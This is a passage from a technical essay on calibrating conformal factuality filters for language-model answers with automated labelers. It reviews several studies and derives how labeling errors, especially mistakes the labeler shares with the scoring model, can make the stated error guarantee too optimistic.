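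A program also applies the same rule to every claim, while people get tired or change their minds about borderline cases. This helps with exchangeability, as long as the model, the prompt and the evidence stay fixed. But companies update their models, and replacing the judge can change many labels. When Amatya and colleagues graded short answers with GPT-4o and then again with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, up to a third of the labels on one benchmark changed.

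Finally, programs may make fewer careless mistakes than crowd workers. The *DeepFact* experts' preference for the verifier supports this, as does Mohri and Hashimoto's experience with crowd labels. A program can read all ten search results for every claim, but an annotator paid 12 cents per claim doesn't have time to.

### The case against them

The main objection to automated fact-checkers is that their mistakes are systematic. A checker that infers nationality from names can make the same mistake about anyone with a Nigerian name, whereas a tired annotator might miss an error in one biography and catch the same kind of error in the next. A majority vote among three human annotators removes many individual slips, but running the same checker three times would mostly repeat its bias.

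The bias is worse if the checker shares it with the model that wrote the answer. As a rough illustration, Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT, checking without passages, caught about a quarter of the unsupported claims in InstructGPT's biographies but only about a sixth of those in its own. The biographies differ in other ways, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap. ChatGPT did far better on both with passages from Wikipedia, which is a strong reason to give a checker outside evidence even when the model seems to know the subject.

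When a fact-checker uses outside evidence, its labels depend on the source of that evidence. Switching from web results to Wikipedia changed about a quarter of VeriScore's verdicts on the longer biographies. A search engine also selects sources in ways the user doesn't see. In DeVerna and colleagues' study, the GPT models mostly cited reliable sites, but those sites leaned left, as measured by who shares them on Twitter. A preference like this could affect labels on political claims without affecting those on birth dates.

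Running the checker on two sources and sending the claims with conflicting verdicts to people would limit the dependence on a single source. At the rate of conflict in Amatya and colleagues' data, people would label about 425 of the 1,700 claims in a fifty-answer calibration set, which would cost about $1,060 for one professional label each. They would still not see a false claim that both sources support, such as an error that a news site had copied from Wikipedia.

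## Conformal studies calibrated on automated labels

In five conformal studies, one from 2024 and four from 2026, a language model labelled most or all of the claims. The researchers then calibrated the filter on some of the labelled answers and tested it on the rest.

| Study | Questions or images | Labeler | Reference | Human check of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherian and colleagues, biographies | 8,516 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Wikipedia passages | none reported |
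| Cherian and colleagues, medical questions | about 4,300 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | the benchmark's answer, written by physicians for 201 questions | none reported |
| *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, biographies and medical questions | 2,000 of each | GPT-3.5-Turbo (labels from Cherian and colleagues) | as above | none described |
| The same study, ExpertQA | 2,000 | subject experts | the experts' judgment | labels are human |
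| Chen and colleagues | 601 biographies, 1,050 mathematics problems, 1,000 search queries | gpt-5-nano | a Wikipedia page, notes written by gpt-5-nano, or a passage from the dataset | two students, 200 biography claims |
| *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* | 2,400 | GPT-4o | none named | 40 claims |
| Atabuzzaman and colleagues, photographs of birds, cars and dogs, and invoices | 1,016 | GPT-5.4 | the image | one person, 372 claims |
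| Atabuzzaman and colleagues, everyday scenes | 500 | GPT-4o (labels from an earlier study) | the image | correlation with human raters of 0.85 |

### One model in three roles

Cherian and colleagues needed thousands of labelled biographies because their method adjusts the filter to the subject, so that the stated probability holds for obscure people as well as famous ones. Labelling that many by hand was too expensive, so they adapted Min and colleagues' automatic estimator. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the biographies, GPT-4o split them into claims, and a language model judged each claim against Wikipedia passages. Their June 2024 preprint doesn't name the judging model, but *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, which reuses the labels, identifies it as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

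GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the biographies, labelled them, and produced the main confidence score by frequency scoring, which ranks a falsehood high if the model tends to repeat it. If the Wikipedia passage is unclear, the model may then label the same falsehood as supported. The passages make this less likely, but when it happens, the labeler accepts the kind of false claim that should have set r.

The prompt for each claim also showed the labeler its verdicts on the claims it had already judged in that answer, which Cherian and colleagues included for consistency. This stops the labeler from accepting a birth year and then rejecting the age that follows from it, but it also lets one mistake cause others. A labeler that has accepted "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" may be more likely to accept that he grew up in Lagos.

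To see the effect on r, suppose an answer contains three false claims and the labeler misses each one 20% of the time. If it misses all three, the answer counts as having no errors. This happens in 0.8% of such answers if the misses are independent, and in 20% if the labeler always misses either all three or none. The theorem still holds, but the labels are further from the truth.

A large calibration set can make automated labels look more reliable than they are. In one test, Cherian and colleagues calibrated on 7,246 biographies. For the standard filter with a 90% target, a set that size would reduce the standard deviation of the true rate to about 0.4 percentage points. Nobody has published a comparable figure for error in the labels, and Cherian and colleagues' preprint does not compare them with human labels. The biography filter also had an easier target, since it allowed up to three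 false claims per answer.

### Labels passed from study to study

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* took 2,000 biographies (53,804 labelled claims) and 2,000 medical answers (33,833 labelled claims) from this collection and calibrated on 1,500 of each. Its method, MACI, allows no false claims, so a single wrong label matters more than under the easier target. The paper's description of the data calls the labels "ground truth" and mentions no further check.

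One of its printed examples shows why a check would have been useful. GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked how reactive arthritis differs from arthritis in general, and its answer listed joint pain, swelling and stiffness among the symptoms. The label for stiffness is "false", although stiffness is a usual symptom of the disease. The benchmark's answer probably didn't mention it. The example is meant to show that MACI removes every false claim while a competing filter keeps some, but the competing filter was right to keep the stiffness claim.

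This false rejection doesn't endanger the user, but it skews the comparison between the two filters. The filter that keeps a true medical fact missing from the benchmark is scored as worse than the one that removes it.

### What the human checks found

Chen and colleagues conclude that gpt-5-nano performs on par with individual human annotators. They compared it with two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%.

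The comparison supports that conclusion, but the students' labels are a low standard, so a model could match them and still make many mistakes. Min and colleagues' freelancers, who also checked biographies against Wikipedia, agreed with each other on 88 to 96% of claims.

We can also estimate from the three percentages how often the model contradicted both students. The students disagreed on 54 claims, where a yes-or-no labeler has to match one of them. On the 146 claims where they agreed, the model matched them on about 127, or 87%. (The calculation gives 126.5, so at least one label was probably missing or irregular.) The model therefore contradicted both students on nearly 10% of the sample. Those are the most likely errors, but the comparison doesn't show how many were false acceptances.

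The prompt for biographies required gpt-5-nano to quote the supporting text, explain its decision and answer "false" if the matter was ambiguous. The prompt for questions with a known answer was less clear. It defined a claim as true if the reference supported it or it matched the known answer, and as false if it contradicted the reference, or if it was unsupported and also contradicted the known answer. A wrong intermediate step in a mathematics problem can meet neither definition, because it may be missing from the reference without contradicting the final answer, but the prompt still required a yes or a no.

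Chen and colleagues had gpt-5-nano write the mathematics references as general notes on the definitions and theorems each problem needs, and told it not to include any solution steps. A claim such as "the slope is 3" can't appear in these notes, so the labeler often has to do the calculation itself. In some experiments gpt-5-nano also wrote the answer, so one model produced the reference, the answer, the list of claims and the labels. The students checked only biographies, so their agreement with the model is not evidence about the mathematics labels.

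*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* gives a general definition of a label that allows for an entailment model with a cut-off, but in its experiments GPT-4o marked each claim correct or incorrect. The answers came from smaller open models and covered eight categories, such as cities, films and landmarks, with 300 answers in each. The description of the labelling mentions no reference text. If GPT-4o judged the claims from memory, its labels depend on what it had learned about each subject.

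The human check covered 40 claims and gave an F1 score of 0.898. If that score is for one of the two labels, the only counts that produce it are 22 claims to which both GPT-4o and the human gave that label, and five disagreements. In that case, GPT-4o matched the human on 35 of 40 claims. Reassuringly, most of the disagreements were true claims that GPT-4o had rejected, leaving perhaps one or two false acceptances. But a sample of 40 is too small to measure such a rare error precisely. Two false acceptances in 40 are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 17%.

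Atabuzzaman and colleagues ran the largest check, in which one person and GPT-5.4 agreed on 86% of 372 claims about 50 images. That rate is close to GPT-4o's 35 out of 40 and about nine points above gpt-5-nano's agreement with either student. Kappa was fairly high, at 0.71, because GPT-5.4 had accepted 54% of the claims and rejected 46%, so chance agreement was only about one half.

With one reviewer, there is no way to tell how many of the 52 disagreements were the reviewer's own mistakes. Whether GPT-5.4 had accepted or rejected the disputed claims also matters more than how many there were. If the reviewer correctly rejected 26 of the 202 claims that GPT-5.4 accepted, about 13% of the accepted claims were false, but if all 52 disagreements were over claims that GPT-5.4 had wrongly rejected, none of the accepted claims were false.

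For photographs of everyday scenes, they reused GPT-4o's labels from a benchmark by Li and colleagues, who had found an intraclass correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4o and human raters. This statistic measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the things rated rather than between the raters, and 1 means perfect agreement. It is not on the same scale as raw agreement or kappa, so the 0.85 is not evidence that GPT-4o labelled the scenes better than GPT-5.4 labelled the birds and invoices.

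### Why a validity plot can't expose a bad labeler

Conformal studies usually support their guarantee with a validity plot. The horizontal axis is the target, 1 − α, and the vertical axis is the share of test answers in which the filter kept no claim labelled incorrect. If the points lie on or above the diagonal, researchers call the method valid.

1. The labeler labels every claim in a pool of answers.
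2. The researchers shuffle the pool and split it into a calibration part and a test part.
3. They set the threshold from the values of r in the calibration part.
4. For each test answer, they find r from the same labeler's verdicts and check whether it exceeds the threshold.
5. They repeat the split, often 100 times, and plot the average share of test answers that pass.

None of these steps involves the truth of a claim. Shuffling makes the two parts exchangeable, so by the rank argument from the first section, at least k/(n + 1) of the test answers will pass on average, whatever the labeler did. Even if every true claim in the pool were labeled incorrect and every false one correct, the points would still lie on or above the diagonal.

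Suppose every answer contains one false claim, with a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the labeler misses that claim in 30% of answers. Those answers look clean and get the lowest possible r. For a target of 80%, the threshold is about 0.71, where the 30% of answers that look clean and those whose labeled error scores below the threshold add up to 80%. The plot shows 80%, but the true figure is 71%, because an answer is clean only if its false claim scores below 0.71.

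The gap can be wider if the labeler makes the same mistakes as the scoring model. Suppose the 30% of false claims that the labeler misses are the ones with the highest scores. Then all the labelled errors score below 0.7, and the threshold falls to 0.5. The plot again shows 80%, but half of the filtered answers contain a false claim.

The MACI results show the same thing with real data. At targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, the measured share was within about one percentage point of the target on the medical answers, the biographies and ExpertQA. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled the first two datasets and human experts labelled the third, but a reader could not tell this from the measured shares.

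These results also don't show whether the experts' labels were right. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* describes ExpertQA as the most rigorously labelled of its three datasets. But if the experts who judged disagreements blind in *DeepFact* were right to agree with its verifier, and those disagreements are typical, more than a third of the checkable ExpertQA labels in that sample were wrong. A filter calibrated on such labels would still reach its target on other answers labelled in the same way.

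### What the plots are good for

A validity plot can reveal a programming error or the effect of tied scores. It can also show whether a filter reaches its target for each kind of question or only on average, which the basic theorem leaves open. Cherian and colleagues found that the standard filter's error rate on biographies varied with the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page visits, while their method kept the rate close to the target for every group.

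*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* reports a similar improvement across its eight categories. With answers from Mistral 7B and a target of 80%, the standard filter's measured share ranged from 73% for landmarks to 86% for inventions. The adaptive filter brought every category to between 79% and 82%.

These improvements make the rates measured with the automated labels more even across groups. Whether the filters are equally reliable depends on whether the labeler is equally accurate for each group, and the 40 checked claims, about five per category, are far too few to test that. If GPT-4o missed false claims about landmarks more often than false claims about inventions, the adaptive filter could bring the measured rates together while the true rates still differed.

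The studies mainly aim to compare filtering methods, and imperfect labels are arguably good enough for that. If the labeler's mistakes affect two methods equally, the better method still scores higher. Cherian and colleagues increased the average share of medical claims that survived a 90% filter from 24% to 39%, and random label errors would probably not have produced that gain.

The argument is weaker when a method learns from the labels. In one study, the gain came from adjusting the weights of four confidence scores until the filter kept as many claims as possible at the target. MACI also chooses its weights using labels, though it combines scores from three models that had no part in the labelling. Both procedures favour scores that predict the labeler's verdicts. If the labeler tends to accept claims that sound familiar, the weights will shift towards scores that favour familiar claims,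 and the filter will appear to improve. Both studies choose the weights on separate answers, which keeps the theorem valid, but the weights can still reflect the labeler's habits because the same labeler labelled those answers.

### A test that could expose a bad labeler

To find out whether the stated probability is true of the world, someone has to judge the filtered answers by a better standard than the one that set the threshold:

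1. Calibrate the filter with the automated labels and fix the threshold.
2. Draw new answers at random from the same source and filter them.
3. Have careful people check every retained claim. They should be able to look beyond the original reference and should not see the automated labels or the scores.
4. Count the answers in which every retained claim is true, and compare their share with 1 − α.

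The test is cheaper than labelling a calibration set by hand because nobody has to check the deleted claims. The adaptive filter kept an average of 3.7 claims per answer from Mistral 7B at the 80% target, so 200 answers would contain about 750 claims. At the rate for Niwa and colleagues' professional annotators, labelling each claim once would cost about $1,900, and labelling each three times would cost about $5,600. With 200 answers, the measured share has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 71% from 80%. Fifty answers would be too few.

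The human checks in these studies sampled claims in general and did not concentrate on the ones users would see, so they give little evidence of how accurate the labels are on those claims. The adaptive filter deleted about 84% of Mistral 7B's claims, so at that rate only six or seven of 40 randomly chosen claims would have survived it, and those matter most. A labeler could do well on the other 33 or 34 and still be wrong about confident falsehoods, which are rare in a random sample but common among the errors that pass the filter.

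A cheaper option is to label the test answers with a different automated labeler. Chen and colleagues did something similar, though they didn't present it as a test of labels. In the experiment where thresholds from Mohri and Hashimoto's data failed to reach the target, people had labelled the calibration claims and gpt-5-nano labelled the test claims. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difference between GPT-4's claims and those of the open models, but the change of labeler may have contributed too. Calibrating twice on the same answers, once with human labels and once with gpt-5-nano's, would have separated the two causes.

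Even a clean experiment with two automated labelers can't reveal a falsehood that both accept.

Planted errors avoid part of this problem because the researchers know which claims are false. When Chen and colleagues planted falsehoods to test the confidence scores, they kept only those that gpt-5-nano judged it might have produced itself. Researchers could give the same falsehoods to the labeler, and the share it accepts would directly estimate its false acceptance rate on difficult claims. However, the falsehoods were written to conflict with the reference or go beyond it, so a labeler that reads carefully should reject them all. The test would detect careless reading but not falsehoods in the reference itself.

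## How label errors shift the real error rate

The nine calibration answers in the first section had r values of 0.10, 0.22, 0.31, 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.71 and 0.90. For a stated probability of 80%, the threshold was the eighth smallest, 0.71. A single wrong label can move this threshold up or down.

Suppose the claim at 0.71 is false, but the labeler marks it correct. The next incorrect claim in that answer scores 0.52, so r falls to 0.52. The threshold, which is the eighth smallest value, becomes 0.63, the seventh smallest value with correct labels. Any score below 0.63 would give the same threshold. The new answer had claims scoring 0.95, 0.84, 0.77, 0.66 and 0.40, so the user now sees four of them instead of three. If the labeler's mistakes always lowered the threshold by one place, the user would get an answer with no false claims only 70% of the time, although the stated probability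 would still be 80%.

Now suppose the labeler gets the 0.71 claim right but rejects a true claim that scores 0.86 in the first answer. That answer's r rises from 0.10 to 0.86, which raises the threshold to 0.86, so the user sees only the claim at 0.95. The real chance of a clean answer is between 80% and 90%, because 0.86 lies between 0.71 and 0.90. The user loses two claims because of the mistake, but the answer is no less safe.

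Many label errors have no effect on the threshold. A false acceptance lowers it only if it moves an answer's r from at or above the threshold to below it, which is possible for two of the nine answers. A false rejection raises it only if it moves r from at or below the threshold to above it, which is possible for eight. A labeler could accept every false claim that scores below 0.71 without changing the threshold. For a stated probability of 95%, false acceptances can lower the threshold in only about one calibration answer in 20, and these are the ones with the highest-scoring false claims.

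Each labeling mistake has less effect in a larger calibration set, but a labeler with a steady error rate also makes more mistakes. The gap between the stated and the real probability then depends on that error rate.

### The error level plus δ

The theorem limits how often the user sees a claim that the labeler would reject. To limit how often the user sees a false claim, we need three events for a new answer:

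- F: the user sees at least one false claim.
- R: the user sees at least one claim that the labeler would reject.
- D: the user sees at least one false claim that the labeler would accept.

Whenever F happens, the labeler would either reject the false claim or accept it, so R or D happens too. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If δ is the probability of D, then

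P(F) ≤ P(R) + P(D) ≤ α + δ.

This holds for any labeler and any pattern of mistakes. The conformal method controls α, but δ depends on the labeler and the model.

A labeler with a low error rate per claim can still have a large δ. Suppose the filter keeps 15 claims per answer, and each has an independent 1% chance of being a false claim that the labeler would accept. The chance that an answer contains at least one such claim is 1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%, so δ is about 14%. With α = 10%, the bound on the real error rate is about 24%, so a user who is told "90%" has a guarantee of only about 76%.

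The table gives δ for other rates and lengths, again with independent mistakes:

| Share of retained claims that are false acceptances | 4 claims kept | 15 claims kept | 34 claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.0% | 28.9% |
| 3% | 11.5% | 36.7% | 64.5% |

About one in 33 of the claims VeriScore accepted on web evidence were wrong, which is close to the rate in the bottom row. Long answers are therefore much harder to guarantee than short ones, even with the same labeler.

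The bound is a worst case. The exact relationship is

P(F) = P(R) + P(F without R) − P(R without F).

"F without R" means the user sees a false claim and nothing the labeler would reject. "R without F" means the labeler would reject something in the answer, but only true claims. If the labeler rejects many true claims, "R without F" can be more likely than "F without R", and the real error rate is then below α.

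Javanmardi and colleagues use a similar bound for predicted distributions of opinion. If they calibrate at error level α and large labelling errors have probability δ, the real error level is at most α + δ − αδ. With α = 10% and δ = 14%, the bound is 22.6%, compared with 24% from adding the two. Their bound is lower because they assume that the chance of a large labelling error is at most δ for every input. Labelling errors in text are unlikely to be spread that evenly, since some subjects are harder to check than others.

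### Measuring errors among the retained claims

The 1% in the calculation above is the share of retained claims that are false and that the labeler would accept. It is the product of two rates, so if 5% of the retained claims are false and the labeler accepts a fifth of those, the share is 1%. A better confidence score can lower δ without any change in the labeler, because fewer false claims survive the filter.

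A labeler's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to this rate. Suppose a labeler wrongly accepts 2% of all claims, and the filter keeps the highest-scoring quarter of claims, leaving 15 per answer.

- If the mistakes occur equally often at all scores, they make up 2% of the retained claims and δ is 26%.
- If they all occur among the claims that the filter deletes, δ is 0.
- If they all occur among the claims that it keeps, they make up 8% of those and δ is 71%.

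These three labelers would look equally good in a check of randomly chosen claims.

Showing that δ is small takes a lot of checking. If each answer retains 15 claims and mistakes are independent, δ is at most 2% only if no more than about one retained claim in 740 is a false acceptance. If careful people checked every retained claim in 150 filtered answers and found no false acceptances, they could conclude with 95% confidence that δ is below 2%. They would have to check 2,250 claims, which would cost about $5,600 at the rate for Niwa and colleagues' professional annotators.

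At a given rate of false acceptances, δ is lower when they occur together, because δ is measured per answer, not per claim. At a rate of 1% and 15 retained claims per answer, an answer contains 0.15 false acceptances on average. If they are independent, 14% of answers contain at least one. If they always come in threes, 5% do, and if every retained claim in an affected answer is a false acceptance, 1% do. Mistakes often occur in groups in practice. For example, a labeler who confuses two people with the same name may accept a series of claims about the wrong one.

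However, grouping can increase the real error rate even while it lowers δ. Suppose the filter keeps all three false claims in an answer, and the labeler has a 20% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, δ for such answers is 49%, and the labeler misses all three claims in 0.8% of them. If the labeler always misses all or none, both figures are 20%. The excess over α comes from the answers where the labeler misses every false claim the filter keeps.

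### Why random mistakes usually make the filter stricter

Suppose an answer has five true claims that score above its highest-scoring false claim, and each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong.

- The answer's r rises if the labeler rejects at least one of the five true claims. The probability is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%.
- It falls if the labeler accepts the false claim and all five true ones. The probability is 0.05 × 0.95⁵ = 3.9%.
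- In the remaining 73.5% of cases, r stays the same.

Mistakes in five labels could raise r, and a mistake in only one could lower it. In a completely true answer, random mistakes can only raise r, and with 34 claims they do so 83% of the time. If the most confident claim in the answer is false, they can only lower r, because no true claim scores above it. If one true claim scores above the most confident false claim, the chances of a rise and a fall are almost equal, at 5% and 4.75%.

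To see the combined effect on the threshold, suppose that every answer has one false claim, whose score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and nine true claims, which tend to score higher. Each true claim scores below t with probability t², and all scores are independent. The calibration set is large, and the target is 80%.

With perfect labels, the threshold is 0.80, and 80% of filtered answers are clean. If the labeler gets 5% of all labels wrong at random, the threshold rises to 0.88 and 88% of answers are clean, but the filter keeps only 23% of the true claims instead of 36%.

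Random mistakes have this effect only if the labeler also rejects true claims. If the labeler accepts 5% of false claims at random and never rejects a true one, the threshold falls to 0.79 and 79% of answers are clean. A hurried annotator who marks anything plausible as correct makes this kind of mistake.

### When noisy labels are safe

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem for classifiers in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, which examines what happens to prediction sets when some calibration labels are wrong.

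One experiment used 10,000 small photographs that about 50 people each had labelled, and treated the majority vote as the truth. The calibration labels came from single annotators, who differed from the majority vote on about 5% of images. With a target of 90%, the prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time and were larger than necessary. For one photograph of a cat, the set was "cat or dog" instead of "cat".

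They also proved that the guarantee survives random mistakes under certain conditions. In their model, each label has a probability ε of being replaced by a random draw from all K possible labels. The sets still contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α in either of these cases:

- The score for a label adds its estimated probability to those of all labels that the classifier considers more likely, and the classifier ranks the labels in the right order.
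- The score is one minus the label's estimated probability, the classifier knows the exact probabilities of the noisy labels, and ε is at most (1 − 1/K)². For ten labels, this limit is 81%.

They prove similar results for predictions of numbers, if the noise spreads the numbers out.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that, for any noise that changes how often each label occurs, some score gives lower coverage when calibrated on the noisy labels than on clean ones. They construct this score by giving the best possible value to the labels that the noise makes more common. The noisy calibration data then look easier to predict than clean data, so the threshold is too lenient.

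They tested several kinds of noise on simulated data with ten classes, changing 5% of the labels each time and aiming for 90%:

| How they changed the labels | Coverage of the true labels |
|---|---|
| No change | 90% |
| To a random other class | about 94% |
| From the rarest class to the most common one | below 90% |
| Between the two classes that the model most often confuses | about 89% |
| From the truth to the model's own wrong guess | about 85% or 87%, depending on the score |
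| Chosen to lower the threshold as much as possible | about 85% |

The 94% arises because the sets have to contain 90% of all the labels they are given. The sets contain few of the random 5%, to which the classifier assigns low probability, so they have to contain almost 95% of the others. If the wrong labels are instead the model's guesses, the sets contain nearly all of them and need only 85% of the true labels to reach 90%. The resulting 15% error rate is the worst that the α + δ argument allows, since 10% plus 5% is 15%.

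Changing the rarest class to the most common one resembles careless claim checking. Most claims are true, so a labeler who accepts claims by default changes the rare label, "incorrect", to the common one, "correct". Einbinder and colleagues give a medical example in which annotators mistake the few abnormal cases for normal ones.

The 2022 paper concludes that correcting for label noise is unnecessary except in pathological cases. The longer journal version, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024), shows more generally that the guarantee still holds if, for every number t, a noisy score is no more likely than a true one to be t or less. This means the noise raises the scores overall, though it may lower some of them.

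The argument carries over to claims, with r in place of the score. Write r̃ for the value of r computed from the labeler's verdicts and q for the threshold. If the answers are independent draws from one source, q doesn't depend on the new answer. The new answer is clean if its true r is at most q, so if r̃ tends to be larger than r, then

P(r ≤ q) ≥ P(r̃ ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

A labeler can therefore accept some false claims and still be safe, as long as its false rejections outweigh them at the level where the threshold falls. This condition is hard to check because it depends on the true values of r. Einbinder and colleagues acknowledge this and say each task and type of noise needs its own analysis.

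Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, measure the effect instead of giving conditions under which it is harmless. They consider each class of a classifier separately. For class k, let Δ(t) be the share of examples truly in class k that score at most t, minus the share of examples labelled k that do. If τ is the threshold for that class and the examples are independent draws from one source, the coverage of true members of class k is at least

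1 − α + E[Δ(τ)],

where E is the average over calibration sets. If no scores are tied, the coverage is also at most 1/(n_k + 1) above this figure, where n_k is the number of calibration examples labelled k. The two limits require no assumption about the noise. If Δ is positive at the threshold, the sets are too cautious, and if it is negative, they are too lenient.

The corresponding quantity for claims is Δ(t) = P(r ≤ t) − P(r̃ ≤ t). The real share of clean answers is at least 1 − α plus the average of Δ at the threshold. If no two values of r̃ are equal, the share exceeds this bound by at most 1/(n + 1). In the example with ten claims per answer, Δ at the threshold was 8 percentage points when the labeler made random mistakes in both directions and about −1 point when its only mistakes were accepting false claims.

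Sesia and colleagues also show that Δ can't be negative if the classifier tends to give the true class better scores than other classes, and if the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class and not on the example. The second condition is common in research on noisy labels, but it is doubtful for claims, because it would mean that a labeler is as likely to accept an obvious falsehood as one that appears on a hundred websites.

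Even if labelers made mistakes this way, these results for single labels wouldn't apply to the maximum that defines r. The labeler that accepts 5% of false claims at random meets the requirement, but the filter still fell to 79%, because each missed false claim removes the value its answer should have contributed.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested how random label errors affect a filter for claims about images. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that describes pictures, generated the claims. Each claim's confidence score was the probability that the same model gave to "Yes" rather than "No" when asked if the claim was true of the image. They used 400 images of everyday scenes for calibration and 100 for testing, flipped 5%, 10% or 15% of the calibration labels at random, and averaged results over 20 repetitions.

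| Labels flipped | Threshold | Average share of unsupported claims | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 0.054 | 25.0% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 0.012 | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.001 | 67.8% |
| 15% | 0.964 | below 0.001 | 77.1% |

The target error rate was 0.10, and the real error rate fell further below it as the share of flipped labels grew. Part of this drop comes from answers that lost all their claims, because the average counts an empty answer as zero. But the rate also fell among answers that kept at least one claim, from about 7% with no flipped labels to below 1% with 10% flipped.

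The filter deleted so much because, when 15% of labels are randomly flipped, even a set of entirely true claims appears to be 15% false. The calibration rule adds a safety margin of about 0.054 for 400 images, so it accepts a threshold only if the average apparent error rate is below about 0.046. If every non-empty answer looks 15% false, at least about 69% of the answers must be empty to meet that limit. The observed figure was 77%.

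The experiment's results are consistent with the argument about flips. But GPT-4o supplied the "true" labels, so even the row with no flips includes any mistakes it made, and the test measures only the effect of adding random mistakes to those. The error rate also started at about half the permitted share, which left it a lot of room to rise.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn about systematic bias but did not test it. A labeler that consistently accepts a certain kind of false claim makes the calibration data look better.

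### When the scorer and the labeler share a misconception

A false claim from a popular source, such as the one about Nadiadwala's awards, can get a high confidence score and mislead a labeler that learned from the same source. The labeler then marks as correct the claim whose score should have determined r.

Confidence scores sometimes rank false claims highly. On invoices, Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 gave slightly higher word probabilities to unsupported claims than to supported ones. A careful labeler would catch these false claims, and the threshold would rise to remove them. If the labeler accepts them as correct, the threshold falls.

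To see by how much, take the example with one false claim and nine true claims per answer again. Suppose the labeler still misses 5% of false claims and never rejects a true one, but now it misses the 5% with the highest scores, all those above 0.95. The table compares this with missing 5% at random:

| Stated probability | Permitted error | Real error, random misses | Real error, highest-scoring misses |
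|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 21.1% | 25% |
| 95% | 5% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% | 1.1% | 6% |

The two labelers are equally accurate, and both would pass a validity plot drawn with their own labels. With random misses, a stricter target lowers the real error by about the same amount. With shared misconceptions, the missed claims score above every threshold, so the real error is always five percentage points above the permitted error. At a 99% target, the real error is 6%, six times the permitted 1%. The real error for this second labeler equals α + δ in every row, so the bound can't be improved without knowing more about the labeler.

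At an 80% target, the filter keeps the confident falsehoods whether or not the labeler catches them. With perfect labels, the threshold is 0.80 and these falsehoods count toward the permitted 20%. When the labeler misses them, they don't count, so the threshold falls to 0.75 and the extra errors are the other false claims it then lets in.

The faulty labeler also makes the filter look better, because the filter keeps 44% of the true claims instead of 36% at the same stated probability. Someone who compares labelers by how many claims the filter keeps would choose the one that makes the same mistakes as the model.

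False rejections can hide or even outweigh this problem. If the same labeler also rejects 5% of true claims at random, the threshold rises to about 0.85 and the real error falls to about 15%, which is below the permitted 20%. False rejections may similarly protect filters calibrated with VeriScore, which rejects true claims far more often than it accepts false ones. Because this protection depends on the labeler rejecting true claims, a more accurate labeler could make the filter less safe. If a new version stopped rejecting true claims but still accepted the same false ones, the real error in the example would rise from 15% to 25%.

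Einbinder and colleagues made the closest measurement of this effect. They took examples that the classifier had got wrong and replaced the true label with the classifier's guess, as a labeler with the same misconceptions would have done. Changing 5% of the labels lowered coverage from 90% to about 85% with the simpler score, so nearly every shared mistake became an extra error. In a similar test on numerical predictions, they swapped 7% of the values, exchanging some the model had failed to predict for others it had predicted, and coverage fell to about 83%.

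They describe such noise as adversarial and unlikely in practice without a malicious attacker. That is reasonable for photographs labelled by people, whose mistakes have little to do with a classifier's. It is less convincing when a language model labels its own claims, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did in Cherian and colleagues' study, because a model can label its own false claims as correct without any attacker.

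The simulated test replaced only labels that matched the model's errors, so it measures the effect of shared mistakes but not how often labelers and scorers make them. Researchers could estimate that frequency for claims by having careful people check samples of claims the labeler accepted, drawn from different parts of the score scale. If the labeler's mistakes were unrelated to the score, it would miss about the same share of false claims at every score level. If that share rises with the score, the labeler and the scorer probably have some of the same misconceptions. The highest-scoring claims need the largest sample, because few of them are false and the threshold depends on those few.

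## Calibrating with imperfect labels

A team calibrating a filter can pay careful people to label 50 answers or have a language model label 5,000. The human labels are more accurate, but a threshold set from only 50 answers depends heavily on which answers were sampled. Using 5,000 answers makes the threshold more stable, though errors in the model's labels may make it too high or too low.

### Fifty careful answers or 5,000 cheap ones

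Even with perfect labels, the real probability of a clean answer varies from one calibration set to the next. If no two values of r are equal, this variation follows a known distribution. The real probability for a threshold is the share of all answers whose r is at or below it. For the r of a randomly drawn answer, this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest of n such values, and the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers follows the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1) and its standard deviation is

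√[ k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)) ].

For 50 answers and α = 0.1, k is 46, so the real probability averages 90.2% with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The table also gives the cost of one label per claim at the rate for Niwa and colleagues' professional annotators, with 34 claims per answer:

| Calibration answers | Standard deviation of the real probability | Chance that it is below 85% | Cost |
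|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11% | $4,250 |
| 500 | 1.3 points | below 0.1% | $42,500 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | practically zero | $425,000 |

*Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) describes the same instability in classifiers calibrated on few labels and proposes adding unlabelled examples to the calibration set.

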